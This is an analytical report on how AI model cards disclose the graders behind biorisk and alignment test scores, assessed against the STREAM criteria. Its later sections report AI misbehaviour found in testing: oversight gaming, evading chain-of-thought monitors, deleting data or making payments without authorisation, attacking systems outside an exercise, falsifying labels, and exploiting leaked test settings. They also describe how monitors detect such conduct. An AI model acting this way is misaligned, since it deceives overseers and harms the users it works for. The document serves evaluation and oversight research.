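Reed and colleagues took the highest score that any test in the three reports received on each STREAM criterion and called the result "Best Current Practice". This composite fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the remaining seven. It would earn 12 of 23 points under STREAM's scoring, more than any of the actual reports.

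The seven unmet criteria include giving an example question, fully explaining how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion about risk.

STREAM has 28 criteria, and the paper doesn't explain why the total is 23. Reed and colleagues most likely counted alternative criteria only once, so human and model graders share three of the 23 places and the two kinds of baseline share another three. If so, a developer could fill the grading places by describing human graders, and the figure of 16 would not measure how well developers described model graders.

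The results for individual tests were well below the combined total:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Applicable criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (best result in the report) | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions and WMDP (joint best results) | 5 each | 19 | 26% |

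The number of applicable criteria for each test suggests how Reed and colleagues treated its grader. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline has 19, as in the Gemini report. A model-graded test without a human baseline has 22, which fits the long-form questions. ProtocolQA, a test on finding errors in laboratory protocols, has 20, the number for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. But OpenAI (2025) had rewritten the test's 108 questions so that the model had to answer in its own words, which meant a person or a program had to judge the answers. OpenAI doesn't say which.

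Reed and colleagues seem to have applied neither set of grader criteria to ProtocolQA. If they had applied one, the test would probably have met 11 of 23 criteria, or 48 percent. STREAM doesn't say how to score a test whose grader is unknown, because its grader criteria apply only once scorers know whether humans or a model did the grading. A developer that doesn't identify its grader can therefore be scored on fewer criteria than one that does. Scorers could avoid this by giving zero on all three grading criteria whenever a report doesn't say who or what graded a free-text test.

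The 23 criteria for LAB-Bench in the Claude report are harder to explain. LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test and the report includes human scores, so only 20 criteria should apply. With 11 of 20, Anthropic's best test would tie with OpenAI's. The small difference between the two companies in the table is therefore weak evidence that one reported better than the other.

### Which tests used a model grader

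The paper's text does not discuss the scores on the three model-grader criteria or on the rubric criterion. Those scores are in a colour-coded chart, and Reed and colleagues added supplementary files with the reasons for their judgements five days after the paper's release. The developers' own descriptions show what there was to score. The comparison covered 13 tests:

| Report | Multiple choice | Written answers and other open-ended work |
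|---|---|---|
| o3 | Virology troubleshooting; tacit knowledge | Long-form biorisk questions (graded by o1-preview); ProtocolQA (grader not stated) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Virology Capabilities Test; LAB-Bench | Bioweapons knowledge questions (graded by outside experts); long-form virology, creative biology and computational biology (graders not stated) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; LAB-Bench; WMDP | None |

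Seven of the 13 tests were multiple choice and needed no model grader. Of the other six, one had a named model grader and one had human graders. For the remaining four, readers cannot tell whether a person, a language model or a fixed program assigned the scores.

### OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions

OpenAI's long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and "detailed rubrics" with Gryphon Scientific, a firm it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The grader was a version of o1-preview from before OpenAI added safety measures. OpenAI checked whether the grader agreed with "a trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the grader based on the expert's feedback.

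Applied strictly to this description, STREAM's criteria would give roughly these scores, which may differ from the ones Reed and colleagues assigned:

| Criterion | What OpenAI disclosed | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Base model, and that it was the version without safety measures | 0.5 |
| Process | That detailed rubrics existed | 0 |
| Validation | A comparison with one expert | 0.5 |
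| Origin of the rubric | Gryphon Scientific's role and expertise, and changes after expert feedback | 0.5 |

A generous scorer could give the full point for identity, since OpenAI mentions the missing safety measures. But OpenAI also says that it "iterated on the autograder", which could mean anything from rewording the prompt to further training. For process, OpenAI doesn't give the grading criteria or explain how the grader turned its judgement into a score. The half point for validation depends on accepting "trusted biosecurity expert" as a qualification.

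Even this short description lets a reader see that o1-preview was grading later models from its own family, so self-preference is possible. Using a version without safety measures makes sense because an ordinary model might refuse to read answers about biological weapons.

The validation is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many answers the expert read, how often the expert and the grader agreed, or whether the expert checked new answers after the adjustments. If the only comparison came before the adjustments, it applies to a version of the grader that OpenAI no longer used.

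The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests scored above 20 percent in each of the five stages, and OpenAI concluded that they seemed able to put together information on all five. A reported 20 percent would mean a true score of 12.5 percent with the first grader from the earlier examples (90 percent sensitivity and specificity), and about 26 percent with the strict one. OpenAI disclosed too little to rule out either grader.

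OpenAI compared its models' ProtocolQA scores with those of nineteen scientists with doctorates, whose median score was 42 percent. All but one version of o3 and o4-mini scored lower. If the same grader marked both groups, some of its errors would affect both and partly cancel out. But the grading alone could explain the models' lower scores if people marked the scientists' answers and a strict model marked the models' answers.

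OpenAI also warns that the confidence intervals for its scores capture only the variation between a model's repeated attempts at the same problems, and can be too narrow on small tests. It does not mention grading errors, which would widen the intervals further.

### Claude Opus 4's biology tests

In its section on biological risk, Anthropic describes nine kinds of biology test in addition to a final round of expert red teaming, and names no model grader for any of them. The grading it describes most clearly was done by humans. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts marked the answers using a separate rubric for each question. Claude Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 questions, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27.

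Anthropic warns that this test has "low scoring reliability due to human grading", but gives neither the number of graders nor a measure of their agreement, so readers can't tell how large the problem is. It probably doesn't matter much in this case, because the graders would have had to change their verdicts on ten of the 33 questions to bring the model to the threshold.

Scores on the long-form virology tasks were much closer to a threshold. These tasks required a model acting as an agent to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus. Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as evidence that the model did not need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80 percent as evidence that it did. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task and 72 percent on the second. A slightly too lenient or too strict grader could have moved either score across the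 80 percent threshold, and Anthropic does not say who or what graded the tasks.

Both scores are also based on the best of five attempts, so even a small rate of wrongly passed answers can have a large effect on them. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10 percent of incorrect answers, and its mistakes on different attempts are independent. If a model fails all five attempts, the grader will still pass at least one of them 41 percent of the time. A grader's mistakes on similar answers are usually not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower.

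On the creative biology test, a set of questions on engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 percent, but reached 81 percent when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic prefers the average because a malicious user couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. Grader error is another reason to prefer it. If this test were scored as pass or fail, the same grader would pass at least one of 30 incorrect attempts 96 percent of the time. Anthropic also calls the questions "hard to verify", so it is more important to know how the grader verified them.

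For the computational biology tasks, Anthropic says that it graded the output on a continuous scale, which caused "some complexities". Its staff and specialists from Faculty, the company that helped develop the tasks, also read many of the transcripts. Such reading can expose faults that a grader misses. Anthropic also made an important finding, perhaps through this reading, that models could do very well on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results. But the description doesn't show whether the readers corrected any scores.

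### Scoring rules in the multiple-choice tests

One of the paper's case studies shows that a multiple-choice score can mislead even when a program grades the test without error. All three reports include some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had models choose a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which a model has to select every correct answer and no incorrect one. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format did not show the newer model's progress, possibly because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure.

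The human scores differ by format too. OpenAI compares its models with a human average of 40 percent, while Anthropic, which used the harder format, gives an expert average of 22.1 percent. Part of the gap may come from differences between the early question set and the final one. Neither report supports comparing OpenAI's 40 percent with a model's score from Anthropic's report.

OpenAI did name the format, and it could hardly have flagged a departure from a recommendation that SecureBio hadn't yet published. Reed and colleagues argue that readers may not notice how such a choice affects a score unless the developer explains it. They praise OpenAI for explaining its choice for ProtocolQA by saying that open-ended answers made the test harder and more realistic.

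Reed and colleagues report that Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When they added published human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six results and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took the test in its harder format. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists human baselines for the Gemini tests, in brackets. It may have used another version of the report or counted something that Reed and colleagues did not.

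### What later reports can be compared with

The study covers one risk area and one type of test. Reed and colleagues expect that other areas could show different patterns, and OpenAI's report supports this. It names a model grader and gives some validation in two places, but its tests of harmful requests used an unnamed "autograder". In one of these two places, a test of whether o3 stereotypes users by their names, the grader was GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ones but gives no figure.

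The unidentified grader can matter even when scores are close to perfect. On requests for extremist propaganda, o4-mini scored 93 percent, while o3 and o1 scored 100. OpenAI explains that this category had only 30 prompts and that o4-mini correctly refused 28. The difference between the models therefore comes from two verdicts by a grader that readers know nothing about.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and they recommended repeating the analysis on newer models. A fair repeat would have to count the criteria in the same way and allow for the mix of tests in each report. None of the scored tests in the Gemini report needed a model grader, so there were no grader details to omit, whereas a report with ten free-text tests could omit details for each one. For model graders, the share of free-text tests with a stated grader is a better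 starting point than the overall STREAM score. In the spring 2025 reports, two of the six free-text tests had a stated grader, and neither came with an agreement figure.

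## What model reports of 2026 say about their graders

In the spring 2025 reports, developers stated who or what had graded two of their six free-text biology tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, describes two free-text biology tests and doesn't state the grader for either. OpenAI does name the grading model for some of its alignment tests, and for one it prints part of the prompt.

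### Grader details for four tests

The table covers one biology test, one test of harmful requests and two alignment tests. In TroubleshootingBench, the model writes short answers to questions about failed laboratory work. The Production Benchmarks are difficult conversations based on real use. In the deployment simulation, OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of past coding tasks and looked for misconduct. The oversight gaming test checks for good behaviour that seems to depend on the model's belief that someone is grading or watching it.

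"Not found" means OpenAI's description of the test does not include the detail. The entries come from an informal reading of the card and are not an official STREAM score.

| Grader detail | TroubleshootingBench | Production Benchmarks | Deployment simulation | Oversight gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Not found | Not found | Not found ("our monitor") | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Dated version | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
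| Same developer as the tested model | Not found | Not found | Apparently | Yes |
| Modifications | Not found | Not found | Not found | Prompted; no fine-tuning mentioned |
| Rubric or prompt | Not found | Responses must not breach OpenAI's safety policies | Definitions of the two highest severity levels, four examples | Definition, prompt excerpt, examples |
| Gradings per answer | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
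| From verdicts to score | Two ways of counting refusals | Share of safe responses | Share of tasks flagged at each severity | Share flagged among runs graded as aligned |
| Validation | Not found | Not found | Synthetic tests, no result | Not found |
| Agreement figure | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

None of the four descriptions includes a reason for not comparing the grader with anyone. Under STREAM, giving a reason would have been enough to earn full credit for validation.

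### Two biology tests with no stated grader

OpenAI explains in detail how it built TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used, and substantially changed several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a human baseline.

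The description does not specify what an answer must contain to earn credit. Suppose an experiment failed because someone homogenised a tissue sample badly. One model identifies the poor homogenisation, and another recommends a different machine without naming the mistake. A grader checking for the error would pass the first answer, but one checking for a workable correction might pass only the second.

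Astra scored 48.4 percent, above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4 percent, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. If the grader passed every correct answer, it would also have to pass about 19 percent of incorrect ones for Astra's true score to be at the threshold. AISI's petunia grader may have been that lenient, but it marked long protocols, and short answers should be easier to grade.

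OpenAI also appears not to have said how it calculated the scores. Astra's 48.44 percent on 156 questions doesn't match any whole number of correct answers, since 75 would give 48.08 percent and 76 would give 48.72 percent. Its 41.36 percent on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA, the other free-text test, doesn't either, but it does match 134 correct answers out of 324, which would be three attempts at each question. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts, awarded partial credit or dropped some answers.

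Astra stayed below the threshold on only one of the four tests for OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability, ProtocolQA, where the threshold is 54 percent. If its answers were marked by the strict grader from the earlier examples (70 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity), Astra's true score would be about 58 percent, above the threshold. But the threshold is also based on graded answers, from 19 scientists. If the same strict grader had marked those, the corrected threshold would be about 76 percent and Astra would still be below it. Readers therefore need to know whether the scientists and the model had the same grader, which OpenAI didn't state for Astra or o3.

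These omissions probably did not affect the safeguards for Astra. The model exceeded the threshold on the other three tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. The omissions matter more to anyone comparing Astra with another company's model.

OpenAI is much clearer about refusals. It reports each score for these four tests twice, the second time counting refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, counting 16 refusals as correct raised Astra's score from 63.3 to 90 percent, past the threshold of 80. OpenAI identified refusals with automated detectors it calls probes, which can also make mistakes. If six of the 16 had been wrong answers rather than refusals, the adjusted score would have been exactly 80 percent. The card's section on these tests gives no error rate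 for the probes.

For SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI has replaced the single-answer format it used for o3 with the harder format that SecureBio recommends. It also explains that the threshold of 31 percent is an estimate of the experts' 80th percentile score, rounded from their 78th percentile score of 30.8 percent.

### Biology tests that use laboratory data

The other biology tests in the card do not need a language model as grader. There are ten in all. Two have free-text answers, two are multiple choice, and in five a program can compare the model's answers with laboratory results. For example, Astra received 5,000 measurements of how well variants of a viral shell package their contents, then predicted the values for 1,100 other variants. Its score, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement, was 0.528, below OpenAI's preliminary threshold of 0.600.

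The tenth test uses a different kind of model grader. Astra designed DNA sequences to bind certain proteins, and BPNet, a specialised prediction model, estimated how well they would bind. OpenAI is retiring the test because no one had checked the designs in a laboratory, so higher scores might only mean that a model had learned to copy BPNet's mistakes. The same objection applies to any language model that grades biology answers if its grades have not been compared with experts' grades.

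Tests that use laboratory data can still have problems. OpenAI is also retiring one in which the model picks the one protein out of five that binds to a target. OpenAI had kept the number of correct options secret, but some earlier versions of the model worked it out from a setting whose name included "single_true".

The ten no longer include the long-form biorisk questions, OpenAI's only biology test with a named grader in spring 2025. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which reviews earlier model cards, found that closed questions with automatic grading made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. It also found that models quickly reach the top scores on such tests and suggested that harder ones may be necessary. Tests that ask a model to predict measurements are harder,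 and their scoring is easy to explain. But they can't show whether a model would give a novice usable advice in the lab, which is what OpenAI's High level concerns. To test that, developers still need written answers and a human or automated grader.

### The best-documented graders

OpenAI's most informative description of a grader concerns oversight gaming. The grader, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The grader flags a run only if this reasoning suggests that the model behaved as it did because of oversight that might be absent in real use. OpenAI cautions that this verdict depends on interpreting the text and does not prove what caused the behaviour.

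The card includes part of the background given to the monitor for one test, in which an agent attempts very difficult hacking tasks next to a honeypot, a vulnerable server planted as a trap. This background states that the server is a trap and that an agent's general awareness of being in an evaluation does not count as awareness of the trap. Disclosing this rule helps readers interpret the reported rate, which could change a lot if the monitor treated an agent that writes "this is probably a test" the same as one that writes "that server looks like bait."

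Under STREAM's grader criteria, this description would earn half a point or a full point for identity, probably half a point for process, and nothing for validation. The excerpt doesn't include the monitor's general instructions, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often people who read the same reasoning agreed with the verdicts. The published rates cover only runs that another grader had already judged aligned. OpenAI defines what counted as aligned in each test but doesn't name that grader.

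OpenAI measures a model's accuracy as a judge much more thoroughly in its section on monitorability, where it tests whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning or actions. The monitor is GPT-5.6 Sol, at a reasoning effort between "high" and "x-high". OpenAI varies what the monitor can see and compares its answers with labels from a grader. The result is a figure called g-mean², based on the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which are other names for sensitivity and specificity. A squared geometric mean is the product of the two:

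$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

A monitor with 90 percent on both rates would score 0.81, and one with 70 and 98 percent would score 0.69. As with kappa, the single figure does not show the direction of the errors, but OpenAI often explains which of the two rates caused a difference. OpenAI leaves out results based on too few cases, such as fewer than three examples of the behaviour in one group of tests.

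OpenAI's staff also read some of the transcripts. In a test of whether the model asks for consent before risky actions, they found that most of the monitor's misses came from flaws in the evaluation. The monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed confirmation. The labels used as ground truth were therefore open to dispute, which OpenAI learned only by reading the transcripts. The card does not report a similar check of the answers to TroubleshootingBench or ProtocolQA.

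### An exact scoring rule without a grader

Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length and publishes the formula, so readers can check the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, an answer of 2,000 characters is not adjusted, and every 500 characters beyond that lowers the score by 1.47 points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

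The description of the test doesn't name the model that judged whether each answer met the rubric. Astra scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the main HealthBench, a smaller difference than the self-preference Pombal and colleagues measured there for GPT-5. Astra and Sol come from the same company, so a grader might favour both equally, and the gain would then be real. But it might also prefer the style of one of them. Naming the grader would at least show whether self-preference could have affected the scores.

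On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration". It dated the change but did not say whether the error was in how it ran the model or in the grading.

### Model judges that can overrule a program

In several of the card's tests, a program checks whether the agent succeeded, and a model then judges whether the success counts. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from the target, and an "agent-based judge" confirms that it used the intended weakness instead of a shortcut. PostTrainBench Lite measures how well an agent can improve a small language model. An unnamed LLM judge looks for cheating, such as training on the test data, and gives any agent that cheated a score of zero.

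A judge with a veto can only lower the score. Suppose the program accepts 500 of the 869 exploits, all legitimate, and the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of those 500. The score falls by about 3 percentage points. A developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should worry more about wrongful rejections than about accepting an occasional shortcut. Such errors hardly mattered for Astra, since OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

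The card also describes a grader that OpenAI found faulty. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find weaknesses in browser software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had used the benchmark's public grading program, which could not reliably identify the source file that caused a crash. For the Astra card, it added an agent that reviews the work and checks whether repairing the identified file stops the attack. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. The repair check is a good design because it ties the agent's opinion to something a program can test, but OpenAI does not name the agent or report how often it is right.

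### A headline claim that depends on OpenAI's own monitor

In the safety overview at the start of the card, OpenAI states that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim comes from the deployment simulation, for which OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another language model imitated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated the severity of each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

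| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 54,218 | 54,218 |
| Flags at severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

OpenAI gives the counts, so readers can estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the 53 percent reduction has a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 69 percent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

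The monitor's errors are harder to assess. If 20 of each model's flags were false alarms, the real numbers would be 53 for Sol and 14 for Astra, an improvement of 74 percent. Missed cases could make the improvement smaller if the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. This is a concern because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the models' chains of thought, and elsewhere in the card it reports that Astra's are shorter and more often omit the evidence a monitor needs.

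The two models could have behaved equally badly only if the monitor caught far more of Sol's serious misbehaviour than Astra's, say 90 percent against 42 percent. In a separate test in simulated workplaces, 3.4 percent of Astra's runs ended in a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, compared with 18.8 percent of Sol's. Astra probably did improve, but by how much is less certain than "half" suggests. OpenAI advises readers to take the limits of its monitoring into account when interpreting its alignment results.

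OpenAI has tested the monitor, since it mentions that severity 4 has appeared only as a false alarm or in synthetic tests of the monitor's performance, but its description includes no test results. The 107 flags at severity 3 are few enough for people to read them all, and OpenAI prints summaries of four of Astra's. Finding missed cases would take more work. If experts read 1,000 random unflagged turns and found no serious misbehaviour, the true share of missed cases could still be as high as 0.3 percent, almost five times Astra's reported rate. They would learn more from the roughly 7,400 turns that the monitor flagged at severity 1 or 2, where underrated cases seem most likely.

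Results from a second model judge support the claim that the simulation was realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The rate would be 50 percent if the simulation were perfect, but also if Sol could not tell good simulations from bad ones. OpenAI could check whether Sol can tell them apart by giving it obviously crude simulations and reporting how often it identified them.

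OpenAI has since released a card for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found the new model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and more often visibly aware of being tested. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar to the older model's. In the commentary, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible but goes beyond the published numbers. Comparing the monitor with human readers again, on the new model's transcripts, would help settle it.

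Anthropic also based a headline claim on automated scoring when it announced Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It reported that an "automated alignment assessment" had found a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the two share an underlying model. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for the full method, so the announcement alone isn't enough to judge the claim.

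### Safety scores close to 100 percent

In the severe category of OpenAI's refusal test, which covers requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, Astra's responses were graded safe 99.8 percent of the time, up from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader marked only 0.2 percent of Astra's responses unsafe, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about that share. But it could have missed unsafe responses. If it caught only half of them, the true unsafe rate would be 0.4 percent. To show how many the grader misses, OpenAI would have to test it on responses that experts had already judged unsafe and publish the share it caught.

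False alarms matter more in the test of repeated jailbreaks, in which an attacking model keeps trying to get harmful help. Astra passes only if every response is safe. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe responses, and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would pass 100 attempts only 37 percent of the time. OpenAI says responses get worse scores the more they could help with a harmful request, but the text does not give the score at which a response fails.

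### Results from outside testers

The summaries by outside testers in the Astra card often give raw counts. UK AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether it attacked software suppliers outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first total may be 499 rather than 500 because one run failed or received no valid verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Percentages alone would not have shown that the Astra sample was 100 times as large. Neither summary describes how the testers scored the runs, though a program could check whether a label had been changed.

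Refusals can easily make scores confusing, even within a single document. SecureBio reports that Astra scored 57.8 percent on its virology test, leaving out questions the model refused. For the same kind of questions, OpenAI reports 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7 percent of the questions, and leaving those out would give about 60 percent. The remaining difference of about two points from SecureBio's score could come from the pre-release version that SecureBio tested. Readers can work this out because both organisations state how they treated refusals.

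Another SecureBio result comes from a test of evading the screening of DNA orders. A response from a version of Astra trained to be helpful even with dangerous requests was the first to earn full credit on both grading criteria. Experts who reviewed it found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability and left open whether it would work in practice. The rubric apparently did not cover everything that mattered, and publishing only the score would have hidden this.

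### Reporting frameworks and stated reasons for omissions

The large developers present their tests as applying safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to two such frameworks, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) bases its tests of dangerous capabilities on another.

| Developer and model | Framework | Where readers find the methods |
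|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Preparedness Framework | In the card, test by test |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework | In the card |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | In the card, risk by risk |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier Safety Framework | On a separate page for benchmarks and in safety reports |

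A developer can organise its report around its own framework and still meet STREAM's criteria. But because the four companies each have their own framework, readers have no single list of details to expect. The EU Code would not appear in these reports anyway, because the Model Report it requires goes to the AI Office.

Google DeepMind spreads information about its models across several documents, which makes grader details harder to find, even where they exist. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card refers readers to another web page for the benchmark methods. According to the company's frontier safety page, full evaluation results are in safety reports and the model cards only summarise them. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. Under STREAM's single-document rule, a grader prompt on the methods page would probably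 earn no credit, unless scorers treated all these documents as one.

The cards also change after release. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated between February and November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from 13 October, but gives only one date for each. OpenAI's change log for Astra is more useful because it describes each revision. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix so readers could compare Astra with later models. The section list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, already includes a test called "Blocker Deception" where the Astra card had "Coding Deception".

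According to Anthropic's summary, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than Opus 5, scored slightly lower on election integrity (within the margin of error), and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. If a grader had become a little stricter between the two releases, that alone could produce such differences. Anthropic could rule this out by scoring both models with the same version of the grader.

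OpenAI's description of TroubleshootingBench omits the name of the model that graded the answers and the number of times it graded each one, and gives no separate reason for doing so. OpenAI does explain why it withholds other details. It keeps its biological threat scenarios private because they may be information hazards, for which it cites the Frontier Model Forum, and it has shown them to selected third parties. It does not name the software in which Astra found unknown weaknesses, because the makers may not have fixed them yet. It withholds its full report on safeguards because the report contains information that could help attackers. These are good reasons, but they don't apply to the grader's name or the number of times it graded each answer.

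### Independent comparisons of model reports

Several outside projects track what developers disclose, but they mostly don't track details about graders. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 with a "high level of detail" on biology and chemistry, and counted more than ten evaluations. Yet Anthropic had not named a model grader for any of its biology tests. A report can therefore be rated as detailed without giving readers enough information to judge its automated scores.

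The AI Agent Index records safety information about AI agents and writes "None found" where it finds nothing, as it does for how Google isolates Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from other systems. It also links to archived copies of its sources, which is sensible because developers keep revising their cards. For the risks Google evaluated, the agent's entry refers to the report on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grader validated on that model's answers might not be accurate on the agent's transcripts.

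Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns model reports into trading cards, which readers can use to compare safety evidence, find gaps and see what changes between generations. The set includes nine OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. The format would suit grader disclosure because it can show gaps that persist across reports, which are more informative than a gap in a single report. If the cards listed who graded each free-text test, the entry for ProtocolQA would be blank for both o3 and Astra.

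*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta more qualitatively, including Meta's report on Muse Spark. Its author, Samadi, asks whether an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how the company reached it. This is one person's reading, not a scored audit, but it fits the Astra card. Readers can follow OpenAI's reasoning from the 34 flags to the claim of fewer serious problems, and then to the monitoring it added for customers. The earlier step, from what Astra did to the 34 flags, depends on a monitor whose description omits its error rates.
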